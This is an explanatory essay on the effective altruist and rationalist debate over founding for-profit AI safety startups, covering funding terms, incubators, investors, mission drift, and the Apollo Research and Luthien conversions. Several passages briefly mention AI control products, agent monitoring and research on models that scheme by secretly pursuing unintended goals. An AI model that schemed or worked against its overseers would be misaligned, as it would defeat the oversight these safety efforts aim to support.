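# The effective altruist and rationalist debate over for-profit AI safety startups

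## The question, and the incubators and funds behind it

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. The rationalist community grew up beside it around an interest in clear thinking, and many people in both groups concluded early that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Since 2023 they have been debating publicly on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong, whether someone who fears such a catastrophe should found a company that sells safety products.

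An AI safety startup is a for-profit company founded mainly to reduce risks from AI, which it tries to do by selling a product or service. It might sell tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models, or hardware that makes a model harder to steal.

The question came up because of how safety work and the AI labs were funded. Most safety work has been funded by grants, and *Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026) notes that the field has historically relied on a small set of highly trusted grantmakers. Meanwhile OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), were raising billions from investors. Much of that money went into capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful rather than safer. A safety organisation with something to sell could perhaps raise money from the same investors, but it might also come under the same pressures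 as the labs.

Marius Hobbhahn opened the discussion in September 2023 with *There should be more AI safety organisations*, four months after founding one, Apollo Research. In July 2024 Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS, asked why people in the field need help to found projects. Lukas Petersson of the startup Andon Labs wrote in January 2025 about doing safety work as a company in Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator. A month later Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and Trent Hodgeson suggested that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, could be the "clean energy" of AI. In April 2025 Jacques Thibodeau, a safety researcher who was then starting an organisation, asked *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, and in November 2025 Kidd published *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*. Hobbhahn had called for organisations in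 general, but by 2025 most of the discussion was about companies.

### What an investor buys

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, hoping that a few very large successes will cover the losses on many failures. The earliest investors usually get a promise of shares instead of the shares themselves. The standard promise is the SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, which Carolynn Levy created at Y Combinator in 2013. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* explains that the investor pays now, and the agreement turns into shares automatically when the company raises a priced round, meaning a sale of new shares at an agreed price. Usually the only term to negotiate is the valuation cap, the highest company value at which the investor's money can convert.

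The Safe AI Fund offers a simple case. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, started it to back safety and security startups, and the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* gives its terms as $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. How much of the company that buys depends slightly on whether the cap counts the SAFE money itself. Two funding directories, Granted AI and Superscout's *SAIF Safe AI Fund*, describe the cap as post-money, so it does. The fund's share just before the priced round is then the amount divided by the cap:

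$100,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1%

With a pre-money cap, which excludes the new money, the fund would own $100,000 ÷ $10,100,000, or 0.99%. The gap widens when other investors also sign SAFEs. If SAFEs on the same pre-money cap total $1 million, the fund's share would be $100,000 ÷ $11,000,000, or about 0.91%. If the priced round values the company below the cap, the fund converts at the lower price and gets more than 1%. Each later round then reduces every existing holder's percentage.

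The same numbers show why venture investors care so much about how large a company can become. A hundred cheques of $100,000 cost $10 million. If ninety-nine of the companies fail and one sells for $1 billion, an undiluted 1% stake returns $10 million, so the investor only breaks even.

Most AI companies that want both investors and a stated mission register as public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC's charter names a public benefit, which its directors must weigh alongside the interests of shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs. Carol N and Austin, who want more founders to choose for-profit structures, concede that there is little legal mechanism to make a PBC put the benefit first, though the form gives a company some protection from its investors.

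### Catalyze Impact

An incubator helps people start an organisation by offering co-founders, advice, contacts and sometimes money. An accelerator does much the same for teams that already exist. Catalyze Impact is an incubator for AI safety organisations that lets founders choose their organisation's legal form.

Catalyze Impact's pilot, in the winter of 2024/25, had two phases. It planned the first, in November and December, as an online trial for potential co-founders, who would work on joint projects to test how well they got on and develop plans for an organisation. Towards the end, they decided whether to commit to each other, and Catalyze judged whether each pair should continue. Those who continued spent January together in London, with mentors, introductions to funders, and a stipend if they asked for one. Catalyze wanted technical people, generalists who could handle finance, law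 and hiring, and some people who could do a bit of everything.

Catalyze Impact set up separate funding groups for nonprofits and companies. Its Seed Funding Circle, for donors able to give at least $15,000 a year, offers nonprofits around $50,000 to $300,000. Its Investor Network, for companies, is open to venture capitalists and private investors with at least $20,000 a year to invest. In its appeal to investors, Catalyze Impact cited a forecast that the market for AI assurance, the technology for checking and governing AI systems, would reach $276 billion by 2030.

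Three of the eleven organisations in the pilot were for-profit. Thibodeau's company, not yet publicly announced, was a PBC that planned to automate safety research with AI agents. TamperSec, a Delaware corporation that expected to become a PBC, was developing a box that fits around existing AI servers and deletes a secret key if anyone tampers with the hardware. Netholabs, another Delaware corporation, records the brains of freely moving mice to build faithful models of whole brains.

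Only Thibodeau's company explained why it chose to be a for-profit in the profiles that Catalyze Impact published. The founder believed that a for-profit could scale its impact quickly. The plans of the other two suggest that they chose it because hardware is expensive. TamperSec was looking for up to $1.5 million of investment for engineers and product development, and Netholabs wanted investors to fund more recording equipment. The eight others sought between $50,000 and about $700,000, sums that a grantmaker could cover.

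Of those eight, four described themselves as nonprofits and one as most likely a nonprofit. Three more leaned towards nonprofit status but were open to a for-profit structure. These answers are weak evidence that the founders preferred nonprofits, because Catalyze had advertised the programme for technical safety *research* organisations, and research for publication is hard to sell. The choices were also not very firm. Thibodeau soon joined Ronak Mehta, whose Lyra Research was another of the eleven, to form Coordinal Research, which was moving towards nonprofit status by April 2025. Luthien, one of the four that had described themselves as nonprofits, moved towards a for-profit structure.

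### Seldon Lab and the conversion of Luthien

Seldon Lab is a San Francisco accelerator that accepts only companies and is itself a public benefit corporation. Its founders are Finn Metz, who worked in venture capital and private equity, and Esben Kran, who co-founded the research organisation Apart Research. *Developing the Future of AI Safety Acceleration*, apparently an early version of Seldon's website, promised each company $500,000 to $1 million. For the second batch, the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* listed a lower offer of up to $500,000 each for five to ten teams, with three months of office space, founder events and introductions to customers.

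Three companies from the first batch appear in most or all of Seldon Labs' publicity. Andon Labs tests AI systems by letting them run real businesses, including vending machines. Lucid Computing works on verifying where AI chips are. Workshop Labs builds private AI environments for people and organisations with sensitive data. Seldon reported that the teams in the batch together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

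It is harder to say how much of this was Seldon's doing. When Seldon sought money for its second batch on the funding platform Manifund, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked there what difference Seldon had made compared with what would have happened without it. Kran replied that Seldon had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies, had helped them re-register as PBCs, and had blocked a "predatory" investor who, by Kran's estimate, might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. Kran added that Workshop Labs had credited Seldon with its successful funding round.

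A founder made these claims during a fundraising drive. Even if they are accurate, $565,000 is under 6% of $10 million. Andon Labs had also already gone through Y Combinator in the winter of 2024, according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, so it wasn't starting from nothing. The sales to Anthropic and xAI are better evidence for the narrower claim that frontier labs will pay outside companies for this kind of work. They don't show whether the purchases made anyone safer. Seldon's own list of ways it could fail includes companies moving away from safety-critical problems, which people in this debate call mission drift.

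The second batch ran from January to April 2026 and ended on 16 April with a demo day, where startups pitch to investors. Seldon Lab announced six teams, whose projects included automated cyber defence for critical infrastructure and cheaper ways to observe what AI systems are doing.

Jai Dhyani founded Luthien, one of the six, to turn AI control into usable software. AI control is a set of methods for getting safe results from a model even if the model is working against the people in charge of it. Luthien finished the Catalyze programme as a nonprofit with a seed grant. In 2026 it announced that it was becoming a PBC and gave three practical reasons. Seldon's programme requires a for-profit structure. Grant cycles were slower than the market Luthien hoped to influence, where companies were quickly adopting AI coding agents. The US tax authority had also not yet decided whether donations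 to Luthien would be tax-deductible.

The new company has two safeguards against mission drift. The first is that the founders' shares carry seven times the votes of other shares, so the founders can outvote everyone else as long as they hold more than one eighth of the company. This protects the founders from investors, but wouldn't stop them from abandoning the mission themselves. The second safeguard, meant to address that risk, is a board seat for a director whom an outside "mission guardian" would elect, but Luthien has put off filling it and has set no deadline. Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, had announced its own move to a PBC in January 2026. It went further than Luthien by reserving two board seats for independent directors and paying its old nonprofit a fair market price for its intellectual property.

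### Investors with an interest in safety

After an accelerator, a startup needs larger investors. Forum users repeatedly mention six, which differ considerably in what they say they fund.

Juniper Ventures has the narrowest focus. DNV, a company that has long set industrial safety standards, committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund and describes Juniper as investing exclusively in AI assurance. The fund's first three investments were Apollo Research, Workshop Labs and Alien Labs, which works on verifying the identity of people and AI agents.

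The Safe AI Fund also limits itself to safety and security, but defines them more broadly. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston asks for tools that improve alignment or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), as well as superhuman forecasting, early warning of new pathogens and better tools for negotiating treaties. Ralston would not tell McKay the size of the fund, according to *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. By Granted AI's count, the fund has since built a portfolio of more than 25 companies, which would total over $2.5 million at the standard cheque.

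Halcyon Futures combines a nonprofit with a venture fund, so it can make a grant or buy shares, depending on the project. Metaplanet, the investment vehicle of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, backs many kinds of "deep tech" that it expects to benefit humanity in the long run. It also makes grants to projects that do not suit venture investment. Lionheart Ventures describes its investment focus broadly, as "the wise development of transformative technologies".

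Mythos Ventures is the furthest from a safety fund. When it announced its first fund, of $14 million, it listed hardware, developer tools and foundation models among its interests, and its early investments included stone-carving robots and software that values land for tax purposes. Mythos promises to analyse AI risk before it invests, but its backing is weak evidence that a company is an AI safety startup in the sense used here.

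The incubators and funds on this list are also more closely connected than founders trying to avoid a small circle of grantmakers might like. Metaplanet invests in Mythos. Nick Fitz of Juniper advises Seldon, Juniper has invested in a Seldon company, and Ralston was the keynote guest at Seldon's demo day. Large venture firms bring in new money later, but at the start a safety startup may well be pitching to people who all know one another.

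### Legal form and access to grants

A company can take investment, but it may lose access to grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was a major source of small early grants in this field. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each. Thibodeau, who posts on the EA Forum as jacquesthibs, applied for funding for a for-profit, and the fund rejected the application because "we can't fund for-profits". It invited the team to reapply as a nonprofit, and added that it was generally good for people to run for-profits, which other grantmakers could support. The team had told the fund two weeks earlier of its plan to become a nonprofit, but this was too late for that round.

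The rule seems to have had exceptions. When the fund's managers decided to close it in 2026, its lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that some of the most exciting grants had been legally complex, such as grants to for-profits. The difficulty lay with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund and carried the legal risk. Charities in general can pay companies for services and invest in them, as Manifund points out in its pitch for Surplus, an incubator that began in July 2026 and encourages founders to start for-profits. Surplus had raised $1.5 million for its first batch by the time of *Find funding fast*. Seldon raised money similarly, by letting donors on Manifund buy into it through a SAFE, with any returns going back to the donor's balance on the platform.

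A founder in Thibodeau's position would have more places to apply now. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme that expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, accepts for-profits. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched to succeed the Long-Term Future Fund, also accepts them in principle, but it started with only about $1 million. Donors may soon have far more to give, much of it from people who grew rich at AI companies. Ben Stewart, who works at the philanthropic adviser Longview, drew the opposite conclusion to Carol N and Austin. He argued that if grants are about to become larger and faster, this may be the easiest time ever to found an ambitious nonprofit.

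## The case for founding safety companies

If Stewart is right about the coming grants, that weakens only the supporters' first argument, which is about money. They also argue that companies learn faster than grant-funded groups, that products reach people whom research doesn't, that founders add more than employees, and that the field has too few founders. Most people making these arguments found, fund or train startups, so they know the work firsthand but also benefit if others agree.

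### Capital

Eric Ho gave an early version of the argument about money in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023). Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, but left because of concern about catastrophic risk and planned to start a safety company. Ho argued that donors' generosity limits how far a nonprofit can grow, while venture capital would let many more safety organisations exist and grow quickly. Ho also expected safety companies to find customers. Based on finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go on risk and compliance, or roughly $5 billion to $9 billion for every $100 billion.

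Two months later Esben Kran (2024), in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, set the $67 billion invested in AI each year against $250 million for AI safety:

$67,000 million ÷ $250 million = 268

Kran, later of Seldon Lab, took this gap as a sign that safety work could draw on commercial money. A commenter asked whether the $67 billion already included a lot of work on reliability, security, monitoring and interpretability, and Kran agreed that it did. The ratio therefore compares a broad category with a narrow one, and the true gap depends on how much everyday reliability work counts as safety.

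In BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* (March 2026), Josh Landes and Lysander Mawby used a larger figure for AI venture capital in 2025, about $190 billion. Safety founders would need to attract only 0.13% of that to match Kran's $250 million. Landes works at BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety, and helped start its Incubator Week. Mawby attended the first Incubator Week and is now building a safety company.

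But investors in AI won't necessarily fund safety startups, which have to offer them the same chance of a very large success. Seldon's first batch raised roughly $10 million, about 0.005% of $190 billion, though one small batch can't show how large the market might become. Landes and Mawby themselves call it a hypothesis that safety products will sell well, and want founders to test it. Thibodeau looked for such a market and reported in *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* that outside cybersecurity and evals (tests of what a model can or will do), it was hard to find one that was both large and important for safety.

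In *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, the EA Forum user calebp (2025) made a better argument, because it doesn't depend on the size of the market. Judged by how much good they do, calebp reasoned, donors who share a founder's values already spend their money fairly well, while ordinary investors spend theirs very badly. Suppose a project does 10 units of good with $1 million. If the money comes from donors who would otherwise have funded something worth 8 units, the project adds only 2. If it comes from an investor who would otherwise have backed a company that did no good and no harm, the project adds all 10.

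This assumes that the project stays the same whoever pays for it. In the example, a company could lose most of its value to commercial pressure and still be the better option, but the donor-funded version would be better if the company did less than 2 units of good.

A nonprofit also has a tax advantage, which Carol N and Austin weighed against the chance of growth. If donors give from income that would otherwise be taxed at 37%, the organisation gets 1 ÷ (1 − 0.37), or 1.59 times as much, a gain of 59%. They thought that an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth far more. If the organisation otherwise stays the same size, that chance adds 0.10 × 9, or 90%, to its expected size. That is more than 59%, but not far more, and if the extra chance were below about 6.5%, the tax advantage would be worth more. The comparison also treats a tenfold larger organisation as ten times as good.

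Stewart predicted faster and larger grants, but Austin doubted that money alone would fix philanthropy. When Manifund was raising money for its own projects, each funder asked why another wasn't paying, and they waited on one another for weeks or months. Venture investors, by contrast, compete to get into a good funding round. Stewart replied that funders have less reason to wait for one another once they all have more money than good projects. That seems right if grantmakers are slow because they lack money. Carol N suspected that they were mostly afraid of funding something harmful or poor, and a larger budget wouldn't remove that fear.

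### Feedback from customers

A grant-funded group may wait three to twelve months between fundraising rounds, by Carol N and Austin's estimate, while a company can learn from its sales within days. In a comment quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026), Dave Orr similarly said that nonprofits easily end up doing things that sound good to funders but don't affect the real world.

Landes and Mawby call revenue "a reality check". Researchers can keep a project going for years by persuading grantmakers and colleagues that it matters. If nobody uses the results, the project fails unnoticed and the field learns nothing. A company without customers runs out of money, and everyone can see that it failed, though the reason is harder to see. Landes and Mawby say people may not buy a product because they haven't heard of it, don't think it is worth the price or don't want it at all. Only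 the last of these would show that the idea was wrong.

A more serious difficulty is that a sale measures a product's value to the buyer, which can be much smaller than its value to the world. Kat Woods, in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, points out that customers usually want to improve their own lives straight away, while donors at least want to improve the world. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had neither bought nor sold the system that caused it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which $500,000 would fall on the company that might buy it. The company would lose $500,000 by buying the safeguard, despite the large benefit to the world, so the seller could not learn from a refusal whether the safeguard worked.

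Supporters often compare AI safety to cybersecurity. Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* describes cybersecurity as a $300 billion industry that made the internet economy possible by making it trustworthy. But a company that buys cybersecurity is largely protecting itself. Even Ralston, an investor in safety startups, concedes that some of the most serious dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, probably won't be solved by purely profit-driven approaches. They also need public investment and international cooperation.

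*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* relies on cases in which the law made harm to other people expensive for the company that caused it. xAI restricted its Grok image generator after California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people, and Character.AI announced new safety features after families sued over teenagers' suicides. These cases support the claim that legal pressure creates demand for safety. But both companies responded after the harm was done, which would not help with an irreversible catastrophe.

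In *There should be more alignment-driven startups* (2024), AE Studio, a software consultancy that also works on alignment, argued that if the whole problem is too big for anyone to measure progress, a founder can work on a smaller piece and let customers judge the results. AE Studio acknowledged that methods that sell today might stop working on more capable models, but thought that people could probably detect this and that an observed failure would be more convincing than a theoretical warning. This is reasonable if the method fails early and visibly, but much less reassuring if the first clear failure is catastrophic.

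Revenue is good evidence that a product is useful to its buyers, but it is evidence about catastrophic risk only when the buyers' problems overlap with that risk. *The case for AGI safety products* sets the same condition, that commercial work and work on catastrophic risk must be closely enough related. Ho expected many startups to begin with short-term problems and later be well placed to work on the larger ones.

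### Products as a way to spread safety

Even an excellent safety technique has no effect until someone uses it. Most companies that deploy AI will never read an alignment paper, but they routinely buy software. Landes and Mawby argue that selling safety as a product makes it an ordinary budget decision, which a manager can make without accepting a particular theory of AI risk. They add that governments can require a safeguard more easily once companies can buy it.

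They explain where such products could go by comparing AI with card payments. When a customer taps a card, the shop's terminal sends the details to a payment processor, which passes them through the card network to the bank that issued the card for approval. In a sense all fraud happens at the bank, since the bank releases the money, but it would be foolish to look for fraud only there because another company in the chain may be able to catch it more easily. A request to an AI application also passes through several layers, such as filters, software that chooses which model to use, and monitoring tools, before it reaches the frontier lab's own safeguards. Agents that browse, buy things and run code involve even more layers.

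The comparison is a good argument against leaving all safety work to the labs. It fits misuse by customers best, because a customer's request has to pass through the chain. If a lab uses a dangerous model internally, or a thief steals the model and runs it elsewhere, that use bypasses the outside layers.

Ho's post shows what companies might sell at these layers. It proposed eleven types of product in four groups:

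- For making models robust: software to manage tests, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), evals and audits, and monitoring of models in use.
- For AI agents: simulated environments in which to test them, and a framework that limits an agent to a fixed set of actions.
- For cybersecurity: an agent on each person's device that watches for scams and attacks, and models that look for malicious activity on websites and in applications.
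- For research: interpretability software, data labelled by experts, and companies that automate a job, such as talk therapy, where a better product would require safety research.

Ho acknowledged the weak points of these ideas. An evals company would compete with nonprofits that offered the service free. Customers would mostly use monitoring to catch mundane failures, though it might also give early warning of a dangerous capability. The plan to automate a job would work only if the company's success depended on safety research, and markets where it did were hard to find. Ho also thought the agent products were premature, because there were few economically useful agents in 2023. That objection has since weakened, as Luthien's hurry to reach companies with coding agents shows. Ho later co-founded Goodfire, which works on interpretability.

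Landes and Mawby also offer historical examples. Volvo developed the three-point seatbelt and gave away the patent. WhatsApp put encryption that researchers had already developed into a product with billions of users. Cloudflare began by helping websites deliver content faster and now makes security decisions that affect much of the internet. These companies spread safety widely, but Volvo and WhatsApp already had strong positions in markets for products other than safety. The examples are better evidence of what a successful company could do with its influence than of a new safety startup's chance of success.

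### Founding a company or joining a lab

For many technical people who worry about AI, the obvious alternative to founding a company is a job at a frontier lab. Supporters compare the two by their counterfactual impact, meaning the difference each would make to what would have happened otherwise. A lab hire contributes the amount by which they do the job better than the next candidate, while a founder who starts an organisation that nobody else would have started can take some credit for everything it does.

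AE Studio advised people considering a safety job at a lab to think about building the most ambitious helpful company they could. It expected most such startups to fail and a few to have a huge effect. AE Studio also had a commercial interest in this advice. It wanted to expand its consulting business into alignment, invited investors to hear about safety startups, and was planning a competition with $50,000 in seed funding.

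Petersson made the same recommendation from inside a startup in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, and thought it was harder, though not impossible, to build something in a lab's hierarchy that wouldn't have happened anyway. The startup's first idea failed at Y Combinator. Three weeks after changing direction, it had revenue from AI safety evals, largely because people in the safety community had introduced it to a customer. Its second big customer came through the Y Combinator community.

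Petersson admitted that this market has few customers, since they are often researchers or government employees, and that the most serious problems lie in the future, so a founder can hardly know whether people want the product. This is a notable concession from a founder, since fast feedback is supposed to be one of the main advantages of a company. Petersson advised founders to stay flexible and charge more, since customers with few alternatives are unlikely to leave.

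Landes and Mawby argue that founding a safety company can make a difference even if someone else might have started the same one, because markets leave obvious gaps open for years. People had been paying online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made payments easy for software developers to add, appeared only in 2010. They add that even if a safety product is inevitable, having it six months earlier could matter a great deal.

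The Stripe example applies to neglected problems, and not every safety problem is neglected. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, Apart Research's write-up of its 2024 weekend hackathon for safety startups, reported that more than 20 startups were already working on model evaluations. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wanted more people to build things but warned them not to start "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab". Founding a company has the largest advantage over a lab job when the founder finds a problem that everyone else has missed, but investors may be slow to see a market for solving it.

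Petersson described a founder's impact as magnitude times direction, and thought that some altruists worry too much about direction. Petersson's admittedly uninformed intuition was that the people who did the most good had prioritised magnitude. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that this was probably true but that Petersson had considered only the successes, since the people who did the most harm had probably prioritised magnitude too.

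### A shortage of founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd blames the field's culture for discouraging more people from founding organisations. The founders of effective altruism and rationalism were mostly academics and individual technologists, and their communities still admire original research more than building organisations. Researchers often get more status, better pay and easier access to good offices and advisers than founders do. Podcasts and career guides feature researchers more, and grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations. Kidd adds that the cautious, theoretical people who tend to worry about AI don't usually enjoy pitching to investors.

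The main numbers come from Kidd's own programme, MATS. Applications from would-be mentors were growing 1.5 times a year, and applications from trainees faster still, while the number of researchers at work in the field was growing only 1.25 times a year. The EA Forum copy has higher figures for applications, 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for trainees, but the same 1.25 for working researchers. Kidd wants the field to grow between 10 and 100 times in eight years. At the current rate it would grow

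1.25⁸ ≈ 6

times. Even the lower target needs growth of about 1.33 times a year, and the higher one needs about 1.78.

The figures show that interest in the field is growing faster than the field itself, but not that a lack of founders is the reason. Applications measure how many people want to join, not how many could do the work. The figures also give no reason to prefer companies to nonprofits. Kidd's examples of successful safety organisations include METR, Redwood Research and GovAI, which are all nonprofits. Kidd declared a conflict of interest as a founder and described the post as "hot takes" with less support than its author would have liked.

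A researcher who mentors for MATS objected in the LessWrong discussion that people should usually get some experience in the field before founding anything. A junior employee can rely on a manager's judgement, but a founder has to keep making hard decisions about what would help and may never find out which were wrong. The mentor struggled to think of a safety organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

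Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research startups, but thought people could learn on the job to run other kinds of organisation, including product companies. This is plausible for the business side, since customers will soon tell an inexperienced founder that a product is confusing or too expensive. But customers are much less likely to notice that a product does nothing about catastrophic risk, so someone in the company has to know enough to recognise this themselves.

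## The case against: investor pressure, lost talent and unlimited harm

A founder who understands catastrophic risk well can still build a product that does little to reduce it, because customers and investors pay for something else. Sceptics also worry that people who enter the field to make AI safer will leave it to make AI more powerful, and that a safety company can cause harm far greater than the money its investors stand to lose.

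### How a safety company could drift

Marius Hobbhahn described the problem of incentives in a 2023 comment on Eric Ho's list of ideas for safety companies. His organization, Apollo Research, was then a nonprofit and had been weighing nonprofit and for-profit status.

Hobbhahn imagined a company that sells a product only to pay for its safety research. When it has to choose where to put its best people, it moves them to the product, because it needs the product to survive. Investors, status and growth all pull towards profit, and Hobbhahn thought these forces were much more tangible than anything pulling towards safety.

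Another imagined company sets out to test the most capable AI models, since they are the most likely to be dangerous. Only a few labs build such models, while many businesses use weaker ones and would pay well for tests of their own applications. The company can earn more by serving those businesses, but it then does less about the risk that worried its founders.

Either company can drift from its mission even if everyone there still cares about safety. Each step is easy to rationalise, since more revenue or more staff might help the mission later, and sometimes they do. But some investors will have joined only for the product and some employees will only want to ship it, so turning back may be hard. Hobbhahn concluded that profitable safety work was possible but hard, and advised founders to take money only from funders who fully supported the mission.

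Ho agreed. Another commenter objected that this just meant people do better alignment work when they don't have to worry about profit, which is little help to someone who can't get a grant. That was a good reply in 2023, but it will be weaker if the larger grants Stewart expects arrive. The reply also assumes the company keeps doing some useful safety work after it has drifted.

Nonprofits can drift too. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought that funders' preferences, the AI labs and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area all influence them.

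### Apollo Research's conversion

Hobbhahn returned to the question in *The case for AGI safety products*, published alongside Apollo's announcement that it was becoming a PBC. Hobbhahn argued that selling safety products is a good idea only if what a company learns from them carries over to AGI, defined in the essay as systems that could competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer.

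Commercial safety products can help prevent catastrophe only if future systems resemble present ones and commercial problems overlap with catastrophic ones. Access controls are promising because they keep out human intruders today and might also contain a misaligned model later. Hobbhahn accepted that the case for such products should not convince anyone who thinks safety depends mostly on future theoretical breakthroughs.

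The essay repeats the 2023 warning, calling the problem "getting pulled sideways". A lab that buys safety evaluations may also want capability tests and RL environments (simulated tasks for training models), and selling these may be more profitable. Hobbhahn admitted to being personally concerned about motivated reasoning in such decisions, but expected founders who cared only about profit to do worse.

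One commenter thought founders should worry less about this and build whatever sells, then come back a year later with more money and a large team to make a second product. Hobbhahn had warned against a similar plan in 2023. The commenter's plan depends on the larger team and its investors still wanting to come back.

Apollo Research (2026) said it converted because demand for its research and evals was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It set up a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI agents, and said it would keep expanding its research. Donors would still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, which Juniper Ventures and the Safe AI Fund joined. Apollo described its investors as people who understood and supported the mission.

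Apollo reserved two board seats for independent "mission directors", who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Only one of these seats exists so far, and it is held by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The second will be added when the board grows from three seats to six. At either size, mission directors hold a third of the votes, so they can object but can't win a majority vote alone.

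*Apollo Update May 2026* reports that Apollo Research had changed its main research priority from testing current models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, to studying whether and how scheming would arise in future models. The new work is hard to sell, so the change is some evidence against drift. Apollo also had a product, Watcher, which blocks or corrects coding agents' actions and lets companies review what their agents have done. Apollo planned to publish its monitoring research so that labs could improve their own systems. In September 2026 Hobbhahn testified about scheming before the US Senate.

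Eight months after the conversion, Apollo was still doing the kind of research it had done as a nonprofit. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a company that has just raised money is under less pressure than one that is running out of it. Apollo also plans to start with companies at the frontier and then adapt its tools for a broader market, much like the testing company in Hobbhahn's warning. A better test would be how it divides its staff and effort if the broader market starts to bring in most of its revenue. Hobbhahn thought monitoring was the most obvious candidate for a product that serves both safety and the market, but wrote that this "has not yet been verified in practice".

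### Legal and financial safeguards

Ho recommended PBC status even though it does little to bind directors to the mission. Ho expected investors to be wary of more unusual structures because OpenAI's board had recently dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Ho also saw little benefit in stronger controls for companies that pose little catastrophic risk themselves.

Legal scholars doubt that even the stronger controls do much. Weiss (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that people who try to protect a startup's mission through its formal structure overlook informal control. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* similarly argues that moving formal power to guardians of the mission does little about the informal influence of investors, founders and large technology companies. For example, an investor with no board vote can still refuse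 to fund the next round. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that people with large stakes in future profits will push OpenAI and Anthropic towards profit even if ordinary shareholders have limited power.

These arguments are mainly about labs that need billions of dollars. A startup selling monitoring software needs much less, which should give its investors less influence over it. But if it has only three or four large customers, one of them could have just as much influence.

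A profit cap limits what investors can earn. OpenAI had one but gave it up when it restructured in 2025. Weiss points out that investors may profit in other ways even under a cap. For instance, a cloud provider that invests in a lab can make money by selling it computing power.

A commenter on *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?* suggested that a startup could sell someone an option to buy it for $1 billion. If the company grew to be worth $3 billion, the option holder would pay $1 billion for it and gain $2 billion. The founders and investors would share only the $1 billion, so they would have no financial reason to make the company worth more than that.

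Another commenter replied that OpenAI had tried this with its profit cap, without success. The proposer answered that OpenAI had given itself a reason to reach the cap, whereas the option would send everything above $1 billion to someone else. This difference seems smaller than the proposer suggested, because OpenAI's cap also sent the excess elsewhere, to its nonprofit, and the owners of a company with such an option would still gain from every dollar up to $1 billion. The option holder would also need to care about the mission, since they would profit from any value beyond that.

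The option would also put off venture investors. In the earlier example of a fund that makes a hundred investments of $100,000, one sale at $1 billion only returned the fund's money. If every company in the fund had such an option, at least two would have to reach the limit before the fund made a profit. Another objection in the thread was that a company's value is only loosely related to how much it helps safety, so limiting its value doesn't steer it towards safer work.

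Some supporters of safety startups have suggested a shared windfall trust, through which each company would own a small part of the others. Suppose twenty companies each put 2% of their shares into a trust, and one becomes worth $1 billion while the rest fail. The trust's stake is worth $20 million, or $1 million for each company. A founder who still owns 20% of the successful company has $200 million. The trust would make failure less painful, but it would hardly change what a founder could gain by pursuing the most profitable work. It would also give every member a small financial interest in the winner's growth, even if the winner had moved into capabilities work.

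### Mechanize and the loss of talent

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies and forecasts AI progress, announced a company called Mechanize. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would "enable the full automation of the economy". They called the market "absurdly large" because workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year.

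Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Matthew Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Ege Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Dyos (2025) collected some of the reactions in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic saw the announcement as all but confirming that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into capabilities work.

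On the EA Forum, Chris Leong argued that people had been able to share information freely with groups like Epoch, and donors had supported them, in the hope of making AI go well. If employees leave and use what they learned to speed up AI, trust in these groups will fall, people will share less and donors will hesitate, which also hurts the colleagues who stayed. Leong wanted organisations to consider what the people they hire might do after leaving.

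Another user replied that a forecasting group that hires only people who expect AGI soon will just repeat that view in its forecasts. This is a good objection to hiring by opinion, but Leong had not proposed hiring only such people. Someone else pointed out that a person can expect slow progress and still think that speeding it up would be dangerous.

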